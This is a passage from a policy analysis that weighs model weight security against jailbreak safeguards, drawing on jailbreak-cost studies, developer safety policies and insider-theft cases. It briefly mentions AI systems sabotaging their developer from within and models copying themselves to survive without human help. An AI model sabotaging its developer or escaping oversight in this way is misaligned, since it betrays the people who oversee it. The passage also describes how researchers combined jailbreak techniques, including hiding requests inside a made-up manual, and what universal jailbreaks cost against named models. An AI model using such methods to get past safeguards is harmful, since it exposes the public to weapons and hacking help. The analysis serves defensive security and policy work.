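| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57 points higher than its predecessor. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, and doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The higher failure rate might frustrate an attacker who must break one particular system, but would hardly hinder one who can choose among many.

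There are two likely reasons the effect was so small. One is that the cuts came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so any hacking knowledge in K3 was there before the cuts began, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* were never trained on the forbidden material. The other is that hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model can be good at software with little knowledge of virology, but it is hard to see how it could be very good at finding bugs and bad at finding the ones useful to attackers. Moonshot's comparison can't separate the two explanations. If the second is the main one, filtering from the start would not help much either, and protection built into the weights will be much weaker against cyberattacks than against biological weapons.

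Moonshot told reporters that it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). This is a narrower goal than making the model safe to steal. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The developer of one of those leading models couldn't make the same argument about its stolen weights, because they would be the frontier.

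Leaving an ability out of the weights also denies it to legitimate users. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations find and repair flaws in their own software. A developer that hosts its model can give a vetted security team more help than it gives a stranger, but it can't offer either of them an ability the model lacks.

### What the thief still has to supply

A thief who has the weights still needs enough hardware to run the model, software to spread it across machines, and engineers who can make it work. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so ten Nvidia H200 processors, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, would barely hold them and would have almost no memory left to run the model. Moonshot published the necessary software and a 47-page technical report with K3's weights, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes, but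 a thief may get neither. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. These problems might delay a state with its own data centres and AI engineers by only days or weeks. A criminal group could rent machines and hire help, at some risk of exposure, while a few extremists with a copy of the weights might never be able to use the model unless someone else ran it for them.

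### How close to worthless?

The cost of undoing the built-in protection is part of T, the cost of theft. If T is otherwise $10 million, as in the invented example, spending $200 to remove the refusals adds 0.002%, and spending $50,000 to restore filtered knowledge adds 0.5%. Neither expense would deter anyone who could afford the theft, so the built-in protection is almost worthless against the original thief.

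An amateur with a free leaked copy and $1,000 could afford to remove the refusals, if someone else ran the model, but not to restore the knowledge that filtering had left out. Filtering might therefore stop many people whom refusals would not, but only until someone richer restored the knowledge and posted the result. Tse and colleagues warn that a single altered version can spread to many users.

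A developer that takes theft seriously should therefore assume that its guard, monitoring and refusals will offer no protection once the weights are stolen. Only leaving dangerous knowledge out of training has a fair chance of still hindering an attacker, and it works best where honest customers have little need for that knowledge.

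## What does weight security still protect when jailbreaks are cheap?

According to the second half of the weakest-link argument, a developer whose model is easy to jailbreak wastes whatever it spends on guarding the weights. That follows only if thieves want nothing more than answers that safeguards would block, and the attackers most able to steal a model usually want more than that. Also, while some leading models are easy to jailbreak, others have not proved to be.

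### What a universal jailbreak costs

In July 2026 FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* describes how the researchers collected and adapted 67 jailbreak techniques, largely from published papers, code repositories and online forums. One technique hides the request in a gap in a made-up technical manual. The researchers combined the techniques into 1,000 random mixtures, and an experienced attacker put together 500 more.

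They tried the mixtures on requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they began with eight requests per field and dropped any mixture that worked on fewer than half. They tried the remaining mixtures on another 24 requests, then tried those that passed again on all 72 in the field. A mixture that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak.

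| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random mixtures | Among 500 expert mixtures | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are the money spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Grok was weakest in cyberattacks, where *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $24. The researchers also calculated a stricter figure, which discounts near-copies of the same jailbreak and requires the attacker to confirm that it works reliably. By that measure, a universal jailbreak cost $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, in the four fields where random search found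 any.

The $14,000 for the other two models is a statistical lower bound. When a thousand random mixtures all fail, we can be 95% confident that no more than about three in a thousand would work. At that success rate, an attacker would expect to spend over $14,000 to find one that works.

Biology, the field that matters most to the weakest-link argument, was the only one where random search found no universal jailbreak in any of the four models. FAR.AI's launch post describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as effective in every field, but the technical paper reports no universal jailbreak in biology for that model, even among the expert's mixtures, which had included ten against its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The researchers may have overlooked some, because their automated graders missed a third of the successful biological answers in a check against human judgement. Still, others have also found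 biology better defended. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies says it takes five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

A real attacker might pay more or less than these prices. FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, not automated methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's replies. Such methods cost more to run but do better against the best-defended models. Skilled people also adapt their attacks. Davies reports that the institute broke every system it tested, although the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. But FAR.AI's figures are for an attacker who already has its toolkit, and a novice would have to build something similar or find a jailbreak by hand. FAR.AI also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

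Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, keeps a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single attempt gets harmful help. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had rates of 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. Gemini 4 Neon, released the same week, had rates of 5.7% and 6.2%. One successful attempt is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these rates can't show whether FAR.AI's prices have risen, but they suggest that OpenAI's safeguards were still ahead of Google's.

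In the summer of 2026, universal jailbreaks were therefore easy to find for two of the four models in every field except biology. Nobody knows how hard they are to find for the other two models.

### A jailbroken account and a stolen copy

Even when a jailbreak costs $58, it buys less than a theft does.

| | Jailbroken account | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The developer can log and read every exchange | Nobody else sees the exchanges |
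| Volume | The developer's rate limits and bans cap it | Only the thief's hardware caps it |
| Duration | Until the developer fixes the jailbreak, closes the account or withdraws the model | Permanent |
| Quality of answers | Somewhat worse than normal | Normal |
| Retraining | Only what the developer's own service allows | Anything the thief can manage |
| Which models | Those the attacker can get an account for | Any whose weights the thief can reach |

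The summer of 2026 also showed that a developer can suspend a hosted model or add safeguards to it, which it could not do to a stolen copy. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts, the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the US government, which had learned of their report, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

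The same case shows that a narrow jailbreak may expose little of what a model can do. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic gave only to a few trusted partners for defending software. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers, and the jailbreak exposed none of the hacking ability that set Mythos apart, though stealing the weights would have given a thief all of it.

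Fixing jailbreaks one at a time helps only when a model has few of them. More than three quarters of the expert's 500 mixtures were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one field, so an attacker who lost one could have switched to another the same day. A developer has to block whole classes of attack to keep such attackers out. FAR.AI says that defences already exist against every class it used, and that other developers run them in production. Until a developer adopts them, a jailbreaker may keep access for almost as long as someone who stole the weights, though with less privacy.

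Disguising a request to get it past a safeguard can also make it harder for the model to work on. This loss is now small when an attacker wants facts from a highly capable model, but it may still be large when the attacker wants the model to do a long task. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them with multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length, and just 2% under an automated attack of the kind FAR.AI left out. In an early experiment, however, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40% on average when it had to carry out a task as an agent instead of answering questions.

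Retraining matters most to organisations with specialised needs. A foreign military could train a stolen model on classified documents that it would never send to an American company's servers.

### When theft is still worth the trouble

The strict model of the attacker's choice assumed that both routes give the same help, so nobody would steal a model that was cheaper to jailbreak. To see what happens without that assumption, let A be the value of jailbroken access to a particular attacker and C the value of a copy. A jailbreak is worth A − J to the attacker after costs, and a theft C − T. Provided the theft is worth its cost at all, the attacker prefers it when

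C − A > T − J

If jailbreaks are almost free, J is close to zero, and the developer can deter the theft by making T larger than C − A, the extra value of holding a copy.

For an amateur with one forbidden question, a copy of the weights is worth about as much as jailbroken access (C − A is about zero), so a cheap jailbreak makes weight security irrelevant. But suppose a state would pay $80 million for a copy and $10 million for jailbroken access. To deter it, theft would have to cost at least $80 million if jailbreaks were impossible and at least $70 million if they were free. Cheap jailbreaks therefore reduce the need for weight security, but only by an eighth in this invented case.

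The size of C − A in practice depends on what the attacker wants to do with the model. States have the most obvious reasons to want their own copy. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's report on weight security, thought it plausible that models would have significant national security importance within two years. By June 2026 the US government was restricting foreigners' use of one model. A state at odds with the United States could hardly base its cyber operations on a jailbroken American account, because the developer could read its questions, learn its targets from them and cut off access in the middle of a crisis.

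Safeguards allow much of what a rival state or company wants from a model, such as writing software or analysing experimental data. Paying customers can get this from hosted models without a jailbreak, so how easy jailbreaks are has no bearing on whether a rival would steal a model for such work. That depends on whether the rival can buy access and trust that it will last. Export controls like those imposed on Fable 5 make a copy more valuable to the people they shut out.

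Banerjee argues in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that a thief would learn the model's architecture from stolen weights but not much else about how to build a better model. He allows for exceptions. For example, a thief could ask a model trained on its developer's internal documents about trade secrets. But he suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of those secrets already. If he is right, the main research value of a stolen model is the work it can do. A rival could set many copies to work on AI research without asking the developer for access or revealing what it was studying. Some developers' safety frameworks have thresholds for dangers of this kind that call for stronger security alone.

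Large-scale misuse is also easier with a stolen copy of the model. At Gray Swan's success rate for biological attacks on Gemini 4 Neon, an attacker without a universal jailbreak would need about 16,000 attempts to get 1,000 harmful answers, leaving a long record the developer could find. A universal jailbreak removes most of the failed attempts, but thousands of successful requests may still stand out to the developer. A state with its own data centre could run a stolen model against thousands of targets at once without the developer seeing any of it.

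An attacker also can't jailbreak a model they have no way to use. Mythos 5 was open only to selected partners, and developers keep some models in-house. An outsider would have to steal such a model or get access to an account that can use it. Weight security is therefore just as valuable for these models whether jailbreaking a public model costs $58 or $14,000.

Finally, a developer can improve bad safeguards, but only on models it still controls. Anthropic deployed its classifier guard in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences that July. FAR.AI attributes the strength of the best safeguards it tested to more than a year of work since then. A developer whose model costs $58 to jailbreak could make similar improvements for everyone who uses the hosted model, but they wouldn't reach a copy that had already been stolen. It can therefore make sense to secure the weights before the safeguards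 work well.

A stolen model doesn't become less dangerous when a better one comes out. If it can help someone make a weapon today, a copy will still be able to do so in ten years, unless defences against that weapon improve. However, a company that stole a model to compete with its developer might have only a few months' use of it before it went out of date, which lowers C for that thief. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 as the latest version at the end of June 2026 and had to test Grok 4.5 two weeks later.

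### Harms that take only a few answers

None of this helps much against attackers who need only a little from the model. They can save the answers and share them as easily as a thief can share stolen weights, and the developer can't take the answers back after noticing the jailbreak. A permanent, private copy of the model would give these attackers almost nothing more. For this kind of harm, the second half of the weakest-link argument is right, and spending on weight security is wasted while jailbreaks stay easy.

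Some real attackers seem to be in this position. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. Someone repairing a weapon may need only one good answer. By FAR.AI's stricter measure, a universal jailbreak for explosives cost $164 for Grok 4.5 and $316 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A group that can get its answers for that price has no reason to try to steal the model's weights.

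Such attackers may not need a universal jailbreak. By Gray Swan's figures, if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 18 attempts on average to get one piece of harmful chemical help from Gemini 4 Neon, and about 71 to get it from GPT-6.2 Astra. Many people would be patient enough to try that many times, provided the developer didn't ban them first. A developer that concentrates on stopping universal jailbreaks therefore accepts some risk from narrow ones. That is reasonable when building a weapon takes a long series of answers, but less so when it takes two or three.

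Whether a jailbreak is enough for a cyberattack depends on the target and how long the attack lasts. An attacker can keep using a working exploit after the jailbreak that produced it is fixed, and may need nothing more to break into one badly maintained system. A long campaign against well-defended networks requires new exploits as the old ones stop working, so the attacker has more reason to want a copy of the weights.

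Developers have begun to grade jailbreaks in a way that could capture this difference. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic proposed four criteria, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on (its breadth), how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system based on similar criteria in November 2026. A developer that graded by breadth alone would miss a jailbreak that yields a single very dangerous answer, but under Anthropic's criteria that jailbreak could still score high on the other three.

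For harms of this kind, a developer has to strengthen its safeguards or leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model. Explosives and simple exploits are probably in this category. Biological weapons may be too, depending on how much help an amateur would need to make one. Some researchers think an amateur would need months of help.

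## Do the same attackers face both barriers?

The main objection to the weakest-link argument denies premise 6, that the same attackers can try both routes. An amateur who needs months of help to make a biological weapon is unlikely to be able to break into an AI company and copy its model weights. A state that could do so probably employs biologists who need little help. If safeguards stop one set of people and weight security stops another, each barrier keeps its value when the other fails.

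The objection is right about amateurs and, for the best-known weapons, about states. But some attackers in between could either get around the safeguards or steal the weights, and a thief may pass a stolen model on to people who could never have stolen it.

### Six kinds of attacker

Whether an attacker links the two barriers depends on whether they can get past a hosted model's safeguards, whether they can steal its weights, and how much the model would raise their chance of success (its uplift). The entries below are rough judgements that assume a developer with fairly good security.

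| Attacker | Can they jailbreak a hosted model? | Can they steal the weights? | Would they gain real uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Yes, if a jailbreak is cheap or public | No | Yes, for biological weapons and increasingly for hacking |
| Terrorist group | Yes, if a jailbreak is cheap or public | Rarely, and only with money and skilled hackers | Yes, unless it has its own scientists |
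| Criminal gang | Yes | Sometimes, most likely through an employee's account | Yes, for hacking and fraud |
| Company insider | Yes, and some have less guarded access anyway | Yes, if their job brings them close to the weights | Little, but they could sell the copy |
| Cloud provider's staff | Yes, as ordinary customers | Perhaps, if senior managers help | More for business than for weapons |
| State service | Yes | Probably, for the most capable states | Little for known weapons, more for hacking and AI research |

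Developers learn who misuses hosted models from the cases they catch, which are only some of the total. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. According to CyberScoop (2026), they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, and break-ins linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. So capable spies also use hosted models when that is convenient, even though the developer may detect and disrupt their operations, as Anthropic did in these cases.

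There is much less evidence about who could steal a model, since nobody has confirmed a case. Thefts of other secrets give some idea. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, describes Lapsus$, a hacking group that he said was, with only slight exaggeration, a bunch of teenagers. In 2022 it stole source code from Nvidia and Microsoft, as well as the usernames and passwords of 71,000 Nvidia employees. It first got in by deceiving people and needed no advanced hacking tools. Ladish guessed in early 2024 that most AI companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, which would not reliably have kept such a group out. Some have improved their security since, but the Lapsus$ thefts are a reason not to assume that only states can steal from a large technology company.

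How much AI helps attackers depends heavily on the kind of harm. With biological weapons, it most helps people who have some scientific training but no expertise. With hacking, it now seems to help much more skilled attackers too. According to CyberScoop's account of the threat report, AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. In a story carried by WDBO, Anthropic said that even individuals can now mount attacks that would have been impossible for them a year earlier.

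### The thieves that ASL-3 security should stop

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, explicitly separates the attackers it covers from those it doesn't. Anthropic undertook to make its models highly protected against theft by political hackers, criminal hacking groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets at once with standard techniques.

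The policy leaves out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example by recruiting an employee or devising a new chain of attacks. It also leaves out about ten non-state groups that have state resources or backing and can exploit previously unknown software flaws.

Anthropic leaves these attackers out because it expects the model not to increase the harm they can do by much. ASL-3 protections are for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, but a state that can already make the weapon does not add to that number. The company also has to test whether the model could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and if it could, the policy calls for stronger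 protection. Excluding states therefore relies on a prediction that the tests will find no substantial help, which could be wrong for a later model.

The policy promises strong controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process the weights, but not against "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to those systems or can request it for a limited time. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

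In the changelog, Anthropic justified the narrower promise by arguing that the danger from help with weapons arises when large numbers of people have access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to give them that access. It also argued that too few employees could steal the weights to make much difference to the number of people with access.

Another reason applies to models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. According to the changelog, the danger there is mostly that AI systems will sabotage the company from within, which doesn't depend on anyone stealing them.

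This company policy applies the objection to premise 6. The first two steps are convincing, since anyone with an account can use a public jailbreak, while a single thief adds only one person with access. The third step includes only the employees who could steal the model, not the people they might give it to. Most of the disagreement about the policy is about how many such people there would be.

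Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) kept the same exclusions but gave another reason for them. It said that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take more investment in security than the company had so far made. This reason is much more worrying. Weak security against a state does little harm if the state would gain nothing from a stolen model, but if the state would gain a lot and the developer can't stop it, the developer is accepting a risk.

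### An amateur with months of questions

The February report also describes the attacker Anthropic has in mind for biological and chemical weapons. Making such a weapon takes months, and Anthropic expects a non-expert would need steady guidance throughout, with dozens of queries over weeks or months. The company therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, especially those that leave the model's abilities intact.

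According to the report, the most likely route is a publicly known jailbreak of this kind, one that anybody could find with a simple internet search. Without classifier guards, it says, this would be easy, because many such jailbreaks already get past the trained refusals of most models. The report also covers the alternatives, except for one that it omits for public safety.

| Route to sustained help | Anthropic's assessment |
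|---|---|
| Use a publicly known universal jailbreak | Likeliest route, but the company knew of none since May 2025 |
| Find a universal jailbreak alone | Plausible, but extensive testing has turned up few, and most seem to make the model's answers much worse |
| Obtain a secret jailbreak from someone else | Unlikely, because every buyer would have to keep it from Anthropic |
| Exploit a trusted customer's exemption from the guard | Unlikely but not implausible |
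| Steal the weights | Very challenging for most attackers |
| Use a copy that another thief has made widely available | Unlikely, because the thief would also have to keep Anthropic from finding it and shutting it down |
| Ask only harmless-looking questions | Unlikely, because the guard's design limits this tactic |

A jailbreak would stay secret only if it were worth more to its finder than the reward for reporting it. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 hackers a month take part in its reward programme. It also pays outside firms to search criminal marketplaces for jailbreaks, so an amateur who bought one there would run an extra risk of detection.

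The ranking supports the view that the barriers protect against different people. Nobody in this threat model has the skills to steal a model, and the report treats theft by the weapon-maker as a remote possibility. But an amateur could use a copy that someone else stole, so weight security can matter as much as safeguards in stopping that person, even though they would never face it themselves.

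Under Anthropic's own assumptions, such a copy would be especially valuable. The company had predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. At one day in ten, an amateur would have about 37 days of access a year, interrupted whenever the company fixed a jailbreak. A leaked copy would be available all year, so a 10% chance that one was circulating would give the amateur the same number of days on average. If the leak did happen, the continuous access would suit a project that needs months of steady guidance better than a string of short-lived jailbreaks would.

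Most amateurs, though, would need someone else to host a leaked copy for them. That gives the developer a chance to find the service and get it shut down, as Anthropic expects to do. Stopping its use would be harder if the service were in a country whose government was unwilling to cooperate, or if people with suitable machines shared the copy privately.

Anthropic is unsure about its central assumption. A non-expert might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. A leaked copy of the model would then give them little more than a brief jailbreak would.

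In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low" because its earlier report had overlooked contractors with unguarded access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Their access involved neither a jailbreak nor a theft. The mistake doesn't change the ranking of those two routes, but it shows that a careful list of routes can miss a large one.

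### When stolen tools reach other people

Critics of the May 2025 change replied that people may steal a model for reasons unrelated to biological weapons. Thieves will have more such reasons as models become more valuable. Once a copy exists outside the company, it can spread widely, and people will get better at drawing out its dangerous abilities. Whether the thief needed help with a weapon is therefore a poor guide to the harm that follows.

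Hacking tools have spread this way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit for breaking into iPhones through three sets of users in one year. Its 23 exploits made up five complete ways of taking over a phone. In February 2025, Google's researchers caught a surveillance company's customer using parts of the kit against carefully chosen targets. By the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had put the same kit on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected visitors from one area. At the end of the year, the researchers found it on many fake Chinese financial websites. These attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited, wherever it was, and searched it for cryptocurrency wallets.

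With each step the users had become less selective and more careless. On one site the criminals had installed a debugging version, which left all the exploits and their internal code names readable.

Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't know how the kit passed from one group to the next, but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. The kit may have originated at L3Harris, an American military contractor. Two former employees told the news site TechCrunch that the company's hacking division, Trenchant, had built at least part of it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence with surveillance tools*.

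Peter Williams, a former general manager of Trenchant, is serving seven years in prison for selling eight of its hacking tools to a Russian broker for $1.3 million. daily.dev's *An iPhone-hacking toolkit used by Russian spies likely came from U.S military* links that sale to the spread of the Coruna kit, but nobody has proved that Coruna was among the eight tools. Whether or not it was, Williams was a senior employee who used legitimate access to sell secrets to a broker who could resell them, and ASL-3 security isn't guaranteed to stop that kind of insider.

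Other thieves have kept what they stole. Ladish gives two examples involving China. It used stolen F-35 plans to help build a similar fighter, and it took 22 million records from the American government's personnel office, including details that could be used for blackmail. American diplomats missing from those records stood out as probable CIA officers, and the United States had to withdraw some of them from their posts. In both cases the material was most useful to a state that kept it to itself.

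These precedents suggest that whether a stolen model spreads depends heavily on the thief's motive. A state that wants a model for its own spies or researchers would lose part of its advantage by sharing it, and would risk revealing the theft. A gang or a corrupt employee who steals for money profits by selling copies. But even a state that wants to keep the model secret may fail, because its contractors and staff can leak or sell it.

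Model weights are far larger than an exploit kit and take expensive hardware to run, so fewer buyers could use them. But an exploit loses its value as it spreads, because victims discover it and the software's maker fixes the flaw. Coruna, for example, no longer works on up-to-date iPhones. No software update could remove a stolen model's knowledge of biology, so whoever holds the model has less to lose by passing it on.

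The closest precedent involving a model is the leak of Meta's LLaMA, which happened without a break-in. It shows how fast a model can spread once one holder publishes it, but it is weak evidence of how often a thief would choose to publish. There are too few cases to estimate a rate, so the 5% chance of a leak in the earlier worked example remains a guess, though Coruna is reason enough to set it above zero.

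### Employees as a way in

Another criticism of the 2025 change is that it may weaken protection against the gangs that ASL-3 security is still supposed to stop. Gangs often break into companies by taking over an employee's account. If the company doesn't aim to be safe from employees who can reach the weights, it is hard to see how it could be safe from a gang that has hijacked one of those employees' accounts.

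Anthropic has controls that would help against a hijacked account. It requires a second person's approval for access to the weights, allows only approved devices to connect to the systems that hold them, and makes staff log in with physical security keys. Someone with a stolen password couldn't get in without the key and the device. A gang that controlled the employee's own laptop would get further, but would still have to get past the second approver and the limit on outgoing data. A dishonest employee who understood these controls could plan around them more patiently than a gang could. So a company may well be safer from gangs than from its own staff, but by less than the policy's neat division implies.

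The size of the excluded group matters too. The policy doesn't give the number of employees who can reach, or ask to reach, systems that process the weights. The critics thought it might be a large share of the technical staff. Anthropic could watch fifty people closely, but a group of a thousand would give a gang or a foreign intelligence service many more people to bribe, threaten or hack. A group that large would also cast doubt on the changelog's claim that few employees are capable of theft.

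### The companies that run the servers

In November 2025, another critic argued that the policy promised protection against some attackers Anthropic could not stop. Anthropic sells access to its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights are on computers in those companies' data centres. Under the policy, ASL-3 security covers corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at the cloud providers. With a senior executive's backing, such a team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The critic thought the team could then extract the weights without much difficulty, and concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

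Anthropic staff replied that people at partner companies with authorised access to the weights count as insiders, and that the May 2025 change had excluded sophisticated insiders. They doubted that executives at these companies would approve a theft. They also said that at this level of capability the company is mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and that theft by a cloud provider would add little to that danger.

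The critic replied that no ordinary reader would take "internal employees" to include another company's staff. The exclusion also doesn't clearly cover a technician who can touch the machine but isn't authorized to read what is on it. Cloud companies design their systems to keep such people from reading customers' data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in Amazon's claim that its staff cannot reach that data. But physical attacks on hardware have a long history of defeating such designs.

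The critic's reading fits the policy's wording better. The policy requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the standard even in a partner's data centre, which would be odd if the partner's staff were already out of scope.

Anthropic has the better argument about the danger, at least for biological weapons. A large technology company does not want to make them, and getting caught stealing from a customer would be ruinous. If it did steal the model, it would be to study or compete with it, and it would have good reason to keep the copy to itself. In that respect it would be like states that steal models for their own use. Jailbreaking the model would not serve those purposes, and better safeguards would not deter the theft.

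Cloud providers matter mainly because they increase the number of insiders. A gang or foreign intelligence service that can't find a willing accomplice at the developer can look for one among the people who run the developer's servers. Weight security has to account for these workers even if the cloud provider itself is honest.

### What a state would gain

Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups would gain little from a model's help with known biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment, thezvi (2026) objects that this is close to true by definition, because a well-resourced group is one that could already do the work. But making the work much easier could still lead more such groups to attempt it, or help them finish sooner.

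Anthropic accepts that a model might help even an expert team develop new kinds of weapon. In its August assessment, as thezvi reports, it put the chance that any one such actor tries to create an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. thezvi considers the estimates too low, particularly for large states, given their history of weapons programmes. Even the lower figures aren't negligible, because the harm could be at least ten times that of Covid-19. If a stolen model raised one state's chance of success from 1% to 10%, the danger from that state would be ten times as great.

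This weakens the original reason for leaving states out. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its best model could not yet help well-resourced groups make new biological or chemical weapons. By August, The Next Web reports, the company said its models might give significant uplift to the relevant actors, though they fell short of a redefined threshold. Its weight security was still at ASL-3, as thezvi notes. These actors include moderately resourced teams with expert backing, some of which may be weaker than the states the policy excludes. Still, Anthropic can no longer be as confident that the people who could steal its models would gain nothing from them.

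A state might also steal a model to speed up its AI research, and the critics of the 2025 change had a stronger case here than on biology. One of them conceded that security might do little to stop amateurs from making weapons. But he pointed out that ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model between one that can replace a junior researcher and one that dramatically speeds up AI progress. A rival could use any stolen model in that range to accelerate its own research, perhaps with less care than the developer would take. The changelog discusses what a research model might do inside Anthropic but has little on how a thief could use one.

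This point has become stronger since then. According to The Next Web, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products by August 2026, and the company said this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. A state or company that stole such a model could use it to do its own research.

### Which threats tie the barriers together

For known biological weapons, the two barriers mostly stop different attackers. Amateurs and small terrorist groups can jailbreak a model but not steal it, and states that can steal it need little help. Safeguards keep most of their value here even if a top intelligence service could steal the weights, as long as it keeps the copy to itself. Weight security matters mainly against thieves who would sell or publish the model, so stopping gangs and corrupt employees does more good than stopping states.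 The ASL-3 security standard covers roughly the right attackers, but it requires too little protection against insiders.

The barriers are also largely separate when a state or a rival company wants a model for AI research or for its own secret operations, because a jailbroken account is a poor substitute for a copy of the weights.

Capable criminal gangs are the clearest case of attackers who face both barriers. They can misuse a hosted model, some could steal one with an employee's help, and they could use either for hacking. A well-funded terrorist group without its own scientists is in a similar position, though it would have to hire the thieves. The weakest-link argument comes closest to being true for these two groups, and the earlier advice to keep theft harder than a jailbreak applies most to them.

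Hacking also links the two barriers when different people attack each one. If a jailbroken model can give an ordinary criminal gang some of the skill of a state intelligence service, the gang may be able to steal weights it couldn't have stolen before. A developer's security could then become inadequate, with no change in its own defences, because another developer's safeguards failed. But defenders can use the same models to find and fix their weaknesses first, and it isn't yet clear which side gains more.

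## How do developers' frameworks and the law tie the two together?

Most leading AI developers publish a safety framework, which sets capability thresholds and lists the protections a model needs once it crosses them. When a model could help amateurs make weapons, these frameworks generally call for both misuse safeguards and weight security. They agree much less about models that could speed up AI research. European and Californian rules also cover both protections, but neither set of rules specifies a minimum level of weight security.

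### Anthropic's single ladder

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) divided the dangers of a powerful model into deployment risks, which come from people using it, and containment risks, which come from merely possessing it, such as a thief using a stolen model to make weapons of mass destruction. The policy used a single scale of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reached the third level, ASL-3, if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely or showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. In either case, it needed stronger protection against both deployment and containment risks.

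Anthropic promised to have containment measures ready before training an ASL-3 model and deployment measures ready before anyone used it. This order makes sense because someone could steal the weights as soon as they exist, but couldn't jailbreak the model until they had access to it.

When Anthropic decided which models belonged at ASL-3, it also assumed that the weights would be stolen. It classed a model as dangerous if extra training could make it dangerous for less than 1% of the original training cost. Refusals didn't affect a model's level, because they could almost certainly be trained away within that budget. Anthropic considered them only later, when it tested whether the hosted model was safe to release.

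### Separate rules for weapons and research

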